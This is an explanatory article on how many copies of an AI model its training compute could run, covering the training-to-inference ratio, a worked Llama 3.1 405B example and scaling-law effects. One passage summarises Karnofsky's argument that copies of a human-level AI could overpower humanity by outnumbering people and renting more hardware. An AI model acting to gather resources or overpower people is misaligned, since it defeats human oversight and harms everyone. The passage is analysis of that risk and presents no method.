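# How many copies of an AI model can run on the compute that trained it

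## What the ratio measures and where the idea came from

Training a large AI model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that trained a model could run many copies of it at once. Since about 2020, researchers have used this to estimate how large an AI workforce a developer could put to work soon after finishing a new model. Their estimates differ greatly, partly because future models are uncertain and partly because researchers count different chips or define a copy differently.

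### Training a model and running it

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It handles text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It predicts the next token using numbers called parameters, and large models have billions or trillions of them. The parameters start out random. In a training run, which can occupy a big cluster of chips for months, software feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks and reinforces whatever worked. Training produces a file of parameters, and running the model from that file to produce output is called inference.

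Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and chip speed in FLOP/s, the number of those operations per second. People call both "computing power", which causes confusion in this calculation. A training run uses up a certain amount of FLOP, but the cluster can keep supplying FLOP/s after the run ends.

Generating one token takes a tiny amount of computation by comparison with the whole run. Dividing the large amount by the small one gives the training-to-inference ratio:

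training-to-inference ratio = training compute (FLOP) ÷ compute per generated token (FLOP per token)

Dividing the FLOP used to train a model by the FLOP needed to generate one token gives the number of tokens the model could generate with as much compute as its training used.

A copy of a model means one continuously running session. Converting tokens into a number of copies requires a speed for each copy and a period over which to spread the work, since the same tokens would keep a great many copies busy for a day or far fewer for a year. The natural period is the length of the training run, because that is how long the cluster took to perform the training computation. Two runs with the same ratio can therefore support different numbers of copies. If one developer trains a model in six months and a rival trains an identical model in three months on twice as many chips, the ratio is the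 same for both, but the rival's cluster can run twice as many copies at once. Some authors avoid choosing a period by counting in copy-years, where one copy-year is one copy running for one year. Copy-years measure total work without specifying how many copies run at once.

### Copying a model and training a person

A trained model is a file, so duplicating it costs almost nothing. Often the developer does not need a duplicate, because many sessions can share one stored set of parameters on the same group of chips. But each additional running copy needs chip time. In an interview posted as *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly said that anyone who has the software can copy it freely, but someone has to pay for the hardware.

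Human skill cannot be copied, so a hospital with one good surgeon gets a second only after someone else has gone through the same years of training. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes hiring and training as a severe bottleneck for firms, one that AI workers would remove.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, calls the property "train-once-deploy-many". Because one training run serves every later copy, a developer can justify spending far more on training a model than anyone could spend on educating a person. Epoch AI says frontier models are commonly trained on tens of thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. An "instance" here is a set of chips with the model loaded onto it, which normally serves many sessions at once. Dividing the number of training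 chips by the number of chips per instance therefore gives the number of chip sets, which is lower than the number of copies.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written for decades about software emulations of human brains, explained how their wages would be set in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*. With cheap copying and open competition, he said, the wage for a job falls towards the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. There is only one copy of a human worker, so the training cost is not divided. As the number of copies grows, the training cost per copy shrinks towards zero, leaving nearly all of the wage as hardware cost.

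The advantage covers only work that software can do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* compares AI systems with humanoid robots: a developer could run a very large number of copies of an AI system in parallel, but factories will need years to build similar numbers of a humanoid robot, even after someone perfects it.

### The claim, and whose chips it counts

The central claim is that the hardware needed to train a frontier model can, once training ends, run enough copies of it to amount to a large workforce. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes a version of this claim in his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that the developer can repurpose the resources that trained the model to run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that speed, the number of copies would be well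 below the number of people needed to do the same work, which is one reason to count copies and human-equivalent workers separately.

Writers on the subject also worry about how suddenly the number of running copies could rise. A useful term here is deployment overhang, the gap between the copies of a new model running at its release and the copies that its developer's existing chips could run. If a company releases a model on a small part of its hardware while the rest serves an older model or runs experiments, the overhang is large, and the company could close it without buying more chips. If the new model takes over most of the hardware on release day, there is hardly any overhang, however many copies are running. A high count of possible copies is therefore not enough to show that the number running could jump after release.

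Whose chips belong in the count? Three answers are in use, and arguments about AI workforces often slide between them.

The narrowest count includes only the copies that could run on the cluster that trained the model. It follows from the training-to-inference ratio and can be calculated without information about the rest of the company. In practice, the cluster may not be available to run copies, because the developer may have other plans for it or may have rented it only for the training run.

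A company's whole fleet is usually bigger than its training cluster because it also includes the chips that serve customers and run researchers' experiments. The company's compute allocation is how it splits its hardware among these uses. This is unrelated to the training-to-inference ratio, although both compare training with inference. The number of copies the whole fleet can run is the right count for judging deployment overhang. Unlike the cluster count, it reflects the fact that a new model can replace an older one on the customer-serving chips while the training cluster stays busy.

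Counting all the world's chips gives the largest number of copies. This number is relevant to how much of the economy's work AI could eventually do, and to what might happen if a model's parameters leaked or its developer could rent unlimited hardware. But no single developer controls all those chips, and many of them already run rival models.

### From copyable minds to a count of copies

The idea that minds in software would multiply quickly is older than language models. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer before they learned to build AI from scratch. Copies of such an "upload" would need no childhood or schooling before starting work, so their population could grow as fast as new hardware could be built and paid for. Hanson expected the owners of a well-trained upload to price its labour like software,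 well above the cost of one more copy, to recover the initial cost of training. He also noted, as later writers do less often, that a large family of copies would think alike, which may put it at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that, hardware aside, the marginal cost of another copy of an AI is "near zero", so artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers. He added that it might be more efficient to concentrate the hardware in one very capable system than to spread it over many copies, a qualification that still holds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom again wrote that fast and exact copying depends on available hardware.

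These texts contain no estimate of how many copies would exist on the day the first AI does, because they treat hardware as something still to be acquired. But training a frontier model now requires an enormous cluster, so a developer with a model worth copying already has chips on which copies could run.

Calculating the number of copies requires estimates of how much computation it takes to train a model and to run it. Both estimates came from a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra wanted to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from the computation a human brain performs each second, used it to estimate how much a comparably capable model would need to run, and then estimated how much it would take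 to train a model of that size. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her "transformative model" as one whose many running copies would together have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she described the goal as estimating the cost of training such a model.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scale but says her central date, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. The argument about copies doesn't depend on that date, but it does depend on her estimates of the compute needed to train and to run a model, and the brain is only a rough guide to either amount.

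Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculated this ratio in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He concluded that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, so his figure is in copy-years. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI no cleverer than humans could overpower them by outnumbering them and commanding more resources. He acknowledged that Cotra's report was a bounding exercise, and that he read it as a literal prediction of one system from one huge training run to keep the example concrete. The post begins with the computing power that trained the model, but a few lines later the copies are earning money to rent more hardware, which takes the count well beyond what the training cluster could run.

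Tom Davidson (2023), also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to ask how fast AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. His milestones for automation require both that an AI system be good enough to do a job and that there be enough chips to run it everywhere people now do that job. In his simulations, the supply of chips for running AI rarely held automation back, though he gives the number of copies without saying whose chips would run them. Davidson thanks Shulman for many of the core ideas, and Karnofsky also thanks Shulman, so their two estimates are less independent than their separate authorship suggests.

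Davidson gave the argument its most compact form in a talk that September, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He used just three inputs to calculate how many forward passes per second the training chips alone could sustain: the computation needed to train the model, the computation for one forward pass (a single run through the network, which in a language model normally yields one token), and the length of the training run. He warned that early systems might need a thousand passes to match one second of a human researcher's work, so the number of passes per second is not the number of workers. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expected plenty of compute for running models to be "lying around" if human-level AI took until the mid-2030s or longer. He suggested using it to let weaker models reason at length or try a problem many times, which improves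 their answers but leaves fewer chips for separate copies.

### What sets the number

Model size affects both training compute and the compute needed to run each copy. Compute per token grows with the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process any one token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A developer can overtrain a small model, giving it far more text than would minimize the training compute needed to reach the same quality. This uses more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, also reduces the compute needed for running.

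Hardware limits how many of the theoretical copies can run in practice. Chips generating text often spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, so their utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that does useful work, can fall well below what the same chips achieved in training. For a given total output of tokens, there are also fewer copies if each one runs faster.

Converting copies into workers also requires judging how many tokens match an hour of a person's work, which varies with the task and with how often the model fails. The chips are also in demand for serving customers the model already on sale, running research experiments and, usually, training the next model, often on the same cluster.

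## From a training run to a number of copies

Training a language model with N active parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2N FLOP. Dividing the first by the second cancels N and leaves 3D, so the compute that trained a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model processed in training.

### Where the 6 and the 2 come from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through all the layers of a model with N parameters takes 2N operations per token. Generating a token takes one forward pass, because the chips store results for the earlier tokens and don't have to process them again.

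*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this count and the matching one for training. Amodei, who later wrote of "millions of instances", co-wrote the paper. Both counts exclude the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers, which make up only about 1% of the total in a model of several hundred billion parameters.

Training adds a backward pass, which computes how much each parameter contributed to the prediction error. The software works from the last layer to the first, doing two matrix multiplications at each layer, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One computes how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, which the software needs in order to adjust the parameters. The other computes how the error would change with the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the software needs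 this result to continue backwards. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to the arithmetic of large models, derives both. Together they take 4N operations per token, and the forward pass brings the total to 6N.

Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes close to twice as much compute as the forward pass in ordinary deep networks, though the ratio ranges from 1:1 to 3:1 in unusual cases. The first layer has a ratio of 1:1 because no earlier layer needs the second result, but this hardly matters in a network with a hundred layers. At the extremes, the 3D would become 2D or 4D, which is a small error compared with others in this calculation.

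D has to include repeated uses of the same data. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* calculates the number of passes by multiplying the number of examples by how many times the developer goes through them. If a developer trains on a trillion tokens four times, D is four trillion.

### From tokens to copies

The parameter count N cancels in the division because compute per token is proportional to N in both training and inference. If two developers each train a model on 10 trillion tokens, and one model has ten times as many parameters as the other, each developer could generate about 30 trillion tokens from its own model with the compute used to train it.

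Model size still affects how many copies a given cluster can run. To train the larger model in the same time, its developer needs a cluster ten times as powerful. On the smaller model's cluster, the larger model would take ten times as long to train, and the cluster could run a tenth as many copies of it.

The duration of training therefore has to enter the formula. If training took T seconds, the cluster can perform the same amount of computation again in the next T seconds, generating 3D tokens, or 3D/T tokens a second. If each copy writes r tokens a second, then:

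copies running at once = 3D ÷ (T × r)

D/T is the average speed at which the cluster processed the training text. A cluster that trains a model on a million tokens a second should be able to generate about three million tokens a second with that model, because generation skips the backward pass.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers publish the numbers this calculation needs. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that is now far from the frontier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so N is the full 405 billion.

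The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. Epoch AI also lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is not independent evidence because Epoch AI also calculated it from the parameter count and the amount of data.

The hardware records provide a better check. Meta reports that training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, the standard NVIDIA chip for large training runs at the time. The Llama Team measured about 400 trillion operations a second per chip when training on 16,384 of them, and said that over 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% above the 6ND estimate. A small excess is expected because 6ND omits some computation that depends on the length of the text.

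With D at 15.6 trillion, the training compute could generate 46.8 trillion tokens. If training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster could generate about 5.4 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, or roughly seven or eight English words, the cluster could run about 540,000 copies at once.

The 100 days and the 10 tokens a second are round numbers chosen for illustration. If 16,384 chips had run throughout, Meta's GPU-hours would have taken about 78 days, and the count from the formula would rise to about 690,000. But Meta used "up to" 16,000 or so chips and ran part of the training on about 8,000, so the real duration was probably longer. A 100-day run would have used an average of about 12,850 chips. The calculation covers only the chips that trained the model, out of about 24,000 in the building's cluster.

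### Copies at once and copy-years

One copy writing 10 tokens a second continuously produces about 315 million tokens in a year. Dividing 46.8 trillion tokens by that gives about 148,000 copy-years.

The same model, trained on the same compute, can appear in one headline as 540,000 AI workers and in another as 148,000. Both numbers are correct. The first is how many copies the cluster can run at once, and the second is how many copies the total training compute could run for a year. They differ by a factor of 3.65 because a year is 3.65 times as long as the 100-day training run. For a one-month run the factor would be about 12, and for a one-year run the two numbers would be the same. It would also be correct to describe the training compute as enough to run 54 million copies for a day, although the cluster could never run that many at once.

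Measuring work in copy-years can also make the workforce look temporary, although the chips outlast the training run. If the developer kept the whole cluster generating text for a year, it would get 540,000 copy-years of work and use 3.65 times as much compute as the training run did. Karnofsky's several hundred million copy-years are not directly comparable to a count of copies running at once.

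The table shows how the two measures respond to changes in the example.

| Case | Tokens a second, whole cluster | Copies at once | Copy-years from the training compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 days of training, 10 tokens a second per copy | 5.4 million | 540,000 | 148,000 |
| Same training spread over 200 days on half the chips | 2.7 million | 270,000 | 148,000 |
| 100 days, but 20 tokens a second per copy | 5.4 million | 270,000 | 74,000 |
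| Same chips, 200 days and twice the training tokens | 5.4 million | 540,000 | 297,000 |

If T doubles and D stays fixed, the number of copies halves, because the developer needs only half as many chips. If the developer instead keeps the same chips and trains for twice as long on twice as much text, the number of copies stays the same and the copy-years double. In practice, bigger budgets usually bring both more chips and more text, so D and the ratio tend to grow with the budget.

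Doubling r halves the number of copies but leaves the cluster's output unchanged. The workforce is effectively smaller only if one fast copy can't do the work of two slow ones.

### What the formula takes for granted

The estimate of 540,000 copies is probably too high for most real work, mainly because copies have to read as well as write and because it is harder to use chips fully when they generate text. Some of the other simplifications lower the estimate instead.

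The formula leaves out the computation needed to read input. A model has to do a forward pass for every token of a question, document or computer file before it can respond. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the computation for reading a prompt separately from the computation for writing the response. When the Llama Team tested how fast its model ran, it used 4,096 tokens of input for 256 tokens of output. With that ratio, the chips do about 17 forward passes for each token written, so they could run about 32,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second, instead of 540,000. A model can reuse stored results when a session returns to text it has already processed, but it still has to process new text once. The formula can account for input if r includes the tokens a copy reads, but r may then be far above 10 for a copy that spends its day searching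 through code or documents.

Long contexts also reduce the count. In a step called attention, the model compares each new token with the earlier ones in the session, so the compute per token rises as the session gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because most of their training runs used contexts of only 1,024 tokens. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for writing code, gives the extra training compute per token as 6 × context length × model width × number of layers, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers, so at the 8,192-token context Meta used for most of the training, attention adds about 4% to the 6N. NVIDIA's total for the same model and context length is somewhat higher, about 9% above 6N. Either way the effect is minor, and it largely cancels out if the copies work with contexts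 of the same length.

The compute used by attention is no longer minor when contexts are long. Llama 3.1 can handle about 128,000 tokens at a time. Averaged over a session that fills this window, attention adds about two thirds to the compute needed per token, which would cut the number of copies by 40%. By the end of the session, each new token takes more than twice the basic 2N. An AI agent that works on one task for hours, keeping everything it has read and done in its context, is much closer to this case than to a short session.

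The formula also assumes that the chips reach the same share of their peak speed in generation as in training. The Llama Team reached 38–43% in training, and generation often falls well short of that. If Llama's utilisation in generation were a quarter of what it was in training, the number of copies would drop to 135,000. Operations per second are a poor guide to this loss. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference by their memory and the connections between them, as well as by operations per second.

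Training at this scale uses all the chips in step, so one faulty chip can stop the whole job. The Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Separate copies can run on separate groups of chips, so a fault stops only the copies in one group. The formula slightly underestimates the number of copies because T includes the time lost to interruptions in training, and copies would lose less. The correction is at most about 10%, since more than 90% of Meta's time went to useful training.

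Lower number precision can raise the count by more. Meta trained the model with 16-bit numbers, but a developer can often run a trained model with 8-bit numbers and lose little quality. According to NVIDIA, this doubles the H100's peak speed, from 989 trillion to 1,979 trillion operations a second. If the model's actual running speed also doubled, the example would rise to about 1.1 million copies. The Llama Team measured a smaller gain, of up to 50% in the speed of processing input. It converted only part of the model, because some 8-bit settings occasionally produced corrupted answers that standard benchmarks did not reveal. A developer that already trains in 8-bit numbers would not get this gain.

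6ND is the compute for training in which the model makes a single forward and backward pass over each token of existing text. Developers also have models write text during training and then train them on the best of it. For Llama 3.1, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt, used another model to pick the best one and trained on that. If the answers are of similar length, each token in the chosen answer takes 20N to 60N operations to produce, plus the usual 6N to train on. The total equals the compute needed to generate 13 to 33 tokens, compared with three for a token of ordinary training text. In reinforcement learning, where a model makes repeated attempts at tasks and training strengthens the successful ones, a token that the model writes and then trains on once takes about 8N operations, not counting any other models used to score the attempts.

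If D includes only the original text, 3D is too low, and so is the number of copy-years. The number of copies that can run at once is too low only if T includes the time spent on these later stages. Someone who knows the total training compute, C, can avoid the problem by dividing it by 2N. The number of copies is then C ÷ (2N × T × r), and N no longer cancels.

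## How the number changes as models grow

If a developer trains its next model with 100 times as much compute, the number of copies the new training cluster can run might stay the same or rise 100-fold, depending on how the developer divides the extra compute between a larger model and more training tokens. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes a little under three years.

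### Three ways to spend 100 times the compute

The number of copies that can run at once is 3D ÷ (T × r). If the training time T and the speed of each copy r stay fixed, this number depends only on the number of training tokens D. Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, so a 100-fold increase in compute means a 100-fold increase in N × D. The table starts from the Llama 3.1 405B example, which gave 540,000 copies.

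| Where the extra compute goes | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Copies at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All into a larger model | × 100 | × 1 | 540,000 |
| Equal growth in size and data | × 10 | × 10 | 5.4 million |
| All into more data | × 1 | × 100 | 54 million |

The cluster is 100 times as fast in every row, but in the first row the larger model uses up all the extra speed.

A developer could also get the 100-fold rise with a larger model, if better designs kept the computation per token flat. Flat prices are weaker evidence of flat computation than they seem, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a token at the same price could take about three times as much computation by the end of the period, in which case the number of copies would rise about 32-fold.

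Much of the spread in published forecasts comes from the choice among these assumptions, and the gap widens as compute grows. After a second 100-fold rise in compute, the three counts would be 540,000, 54 million and 5.4 billion.

### The square-root rule

The assumption of equal growth comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), known as the Chinchilla study. Before it, developers used nearly all their extra compute to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The training-to-inference ratio hardly changed across these models, so the number of copies would have stayed about the same for any given training time.

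Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the split that gives the lowest error for a fixed budget. They estimated it in three ways. They trained models of set sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which did best at each level of compute. They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear best size every time. And they fitted all the results to a formula:

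error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. If 6ND is fixed, the error is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. When α and β are equal, this makes D/N a constant, so N and D both grow with the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result and shows that the familiar 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A. With D equal to 20N, the training-to-inference ratio simplifies to √(30C).

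The three methods estimate that D grows as C to the power of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. A 100-fold rise in compute would therefore increase the number of copies 10-fold to 12-fold. The earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues implied an exponent of 0.27, which would give only about 3.5 times as many copies. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than necessary and so understated the value of data.

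Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so the same chips could run about four times as many copies of it.

This is good evidence that the older models were too large, but weaker evidence about today's largest models. The biggest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10²⁶, over 150,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size grow more slowly at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If so, the number of copies grows somewhat faster than the square root of compute. *Chinchilla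 Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams have also found that model size and training tokens should grow roughly equally. It adds that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better.

The rule also minimizes only the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, so a developer that expects to serve hundreds of millions of users has a reason to depart from it.

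### What happened to model sizes

Frontier models stopped growing soon after the study appeared, and then shrank. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times the size of GPT-3, but GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speeds and prices. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens a second for $30. Using a model of serving costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though he said this could easily be off by a factor of two.

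Training compute rose over the same period, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI, though both estimates are imprecise. If active parameters fell eightfold, the training-to-inference ratio rose about 14-fold on less than twice the compute. That would be a faster rise than in any row of the table, because the table covers only cases where models don't shrink. Part of the reduction in parameters was a one-time correction as developers moved from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's, and part was a deliberate effort to make models cheaper to run.

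The numbers are firmer for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta kept the size at 70 billion parameters between Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, but raised the training data from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. Training compute and the number of copies both rose about 7.5-fold, as the formula predicts when all the extra compute goes into data. More generally, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, until recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that trend would raise the number of copies about 50-fold for each 100-fold rise in compute.

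But extending that trend far would be a mistake, because training datasets in Epoch AI's table of these models had stopped growing by 2024. Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion tokens in September 2024, and Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion in July 2025. Tokens per active parameter kept rising because developers activated fewer parameters. Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, took about a thirteenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but its training-to-inference ratio is almost identical because the two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens.

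Active parameters have since started growing again. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 104 billion for Kimi K3 in July 2026, more than three times as many as K2 had a year earlier. DeepSeek's count rose only from 37 billion in V3 to 49 billion in V4-Pro, sixteen months later. If both developers had raised compute fivefold a year, the square-root rule would predict 2.2-fold growth for Kimi and 2.9-fold for DeepSeek, so Kimi grew faster than the rule predicts and DeepSeek much more slowly.

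The sizes of the leading closed models are still very uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined a widely shared estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. The method infers a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. After they removed ambiguous questions and a scoring rule that inflated small models' scores, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.1 trillion. They warned that the difference between the old and new estimates shows how fragile the method is, and that the new numbers should not be taken as the true sizes.

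The two estimates have opposite implications for the number of copies. Grok 4 used about 24 times the compute of GPT-4, and the square-root rule predicts that such an increase would make a model about five times as large. If GPT-5.5 used about as much compute as Grok 4, 9.7 trillion parameters would fit the rule well, while 1.5 trillion would mean it is no larger than GPT-4. The method also tracks total parameters much better than active ones, and only active parameters determine the computation per token.

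The market research firm Omdia found that frontier parameter counts have risen only about 5% a year since 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). At that rate, 100 times the compute would support about 87 times as many copies. But that average spans a period in which model sizes fell and then recovered, and Erdil did not expect models to stay small. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and then a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. Tenfold growth in three years is close to what the square-root rule implies at the current growth of compute, so he thought it somewhat more likely than not that models would grow more slowly than the rule predicts.

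### When the model writes its own training text

Reinforcement learning lets developers use more compute without a larger model or more human text. Each token that the model writes and then trains on takes about 8N operations. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same count. Some developers also run the text through a frozen earlier version of the model to keep the new version close to it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2N for this step, for a total of 10N per token.

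Dividing by the 2N needed to generate a token gives a ratio that is still a number of tokens. If a model trains on D tokens of existing text and R tokens of its own:

training-to-inference ratio = 3D + 4R

With a frozen version, 4R becomes 5R. Suppose Meta had followed Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens of training with reinforcement learning that used an equal amount of compute. The model would have written 11.7 trillion tokens, and the ratio would have doubled to 93.6 trillion. If the reinforcement learning had taken another 100 days on the same chips at the same speed, the number of copies that could run at once would have stayed at 540,000. If Meta had bought twice as many chips and finished both stages within 100 days, the number of copies would have doubled.

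In practice developers discard much of what the model writes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts the two kinds of token separately, with 2N for each token sampled and 6N for each token used in an update. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Divergent Paths* (2026) found that generation took 89% of the compute. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the software dropped all 16 if they received the same score, because equal scores don't show which attempts to reinforce. The 89% figure implies that the model read or wrote about 24 tokens for each one it trained on, so each token read or written adds only about 1.1 to the ratio, instead of 4.

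Because reinforcement learning is mostly inference, it also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for it, compared with 15–35% for training on existing text. A cluster may therefore perform only half as many operations in a month of reinforcement learning as in a month of ordinary training. This lowers an estimate of copies based on the run's average speed, and probably makes it more accurate, because the chips spent much of the run generating text, as they would when running copies.

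The effect of reinforcement learning on long-run growth depends on how much of the compute goes into it. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, reports that labs generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with ordinary training, but wanted to spend more. If most new compute went into reinforcement learning on models of a fixed size, the number of copies would rise in proportion to compute.

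### Limits on text and training time

Models that follow the Chinchilla rule would soon need more training text than any open-weight developer has disclosed using. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens, twelve times what Qwen2.5 used. Training it would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 26 times Grok 4's compute. Training compute would grow that much in two years at the current rate. Overtraining requires even more text. For the same compute, a model with 20 times as many tokens per parameter needs about 4.5 times as much.

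A developer that runs short of text can make the model larger, but the number of copies then stops growing. It can also repeat the text it has. Repeated tokens count towards D like new ones, but the model generally learns less from them. The Chinchilla experiments didn't test repetition, because every run ended before one full pass through its data. A developer could also do some of both. Suppose the rule calls for four times as much text as the developer has. If it goes through its text twice and uses the remaining compute to double the size of the model, it can run half as many copies as the rule predicts.

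The number of copies also depends on training time, T, which the calculations so far have held fixed. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, a 100-day run would lengthen to about 260 days in the time compute takes to rise 100-fold, so the cluster would need to be only 38 times as fast. Llama's 540,000 copies would then fall to about 206,000 if all the growth went into size. They would rise to 2.1 million if size and data grew equally, and to 21 million if all the growth went into data.

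Training runs probably can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a developer with a deadline, who can start now and train for longer or wait and use better hardware. Epoch AI now estimates that if chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). The evidence for the exact limit is thin. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the theory with past runs and found that their lengths fit all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but that the data did not support the theory's account of how developers choose a length.

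If runs stop getting longer while clusters keep growing at the same pace, total training compute would grow more slowly, at about 3.6-fold a year. Under the square-root rule, growth in copy-years would slow from about 2.2-fold to 1.9-fold a year. But the number of copies running at once would grow faster, at 1.9-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, because the clusters would be just as fast and the models trained on them would be smaller than if runs had kept getting longer.

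## Smaller, distilled and sparse models

A cluster can run twice as many copies of a model if each token takes half as much computation. Developers have three main ways to reduce this computation without losing much quality. They can train a smaller model on more text, train a small model to imitate a large one, or build a large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Training a smaller model for longer

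Overtraining costs extra compute once, during training, and saves some on every token the model later generates. The Chinchilla formula, written here with the prediction error under its usual name, loss, gives an estimate of the exchange rate:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants from their training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* found a mistake in their fit and gave corrected values.

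| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
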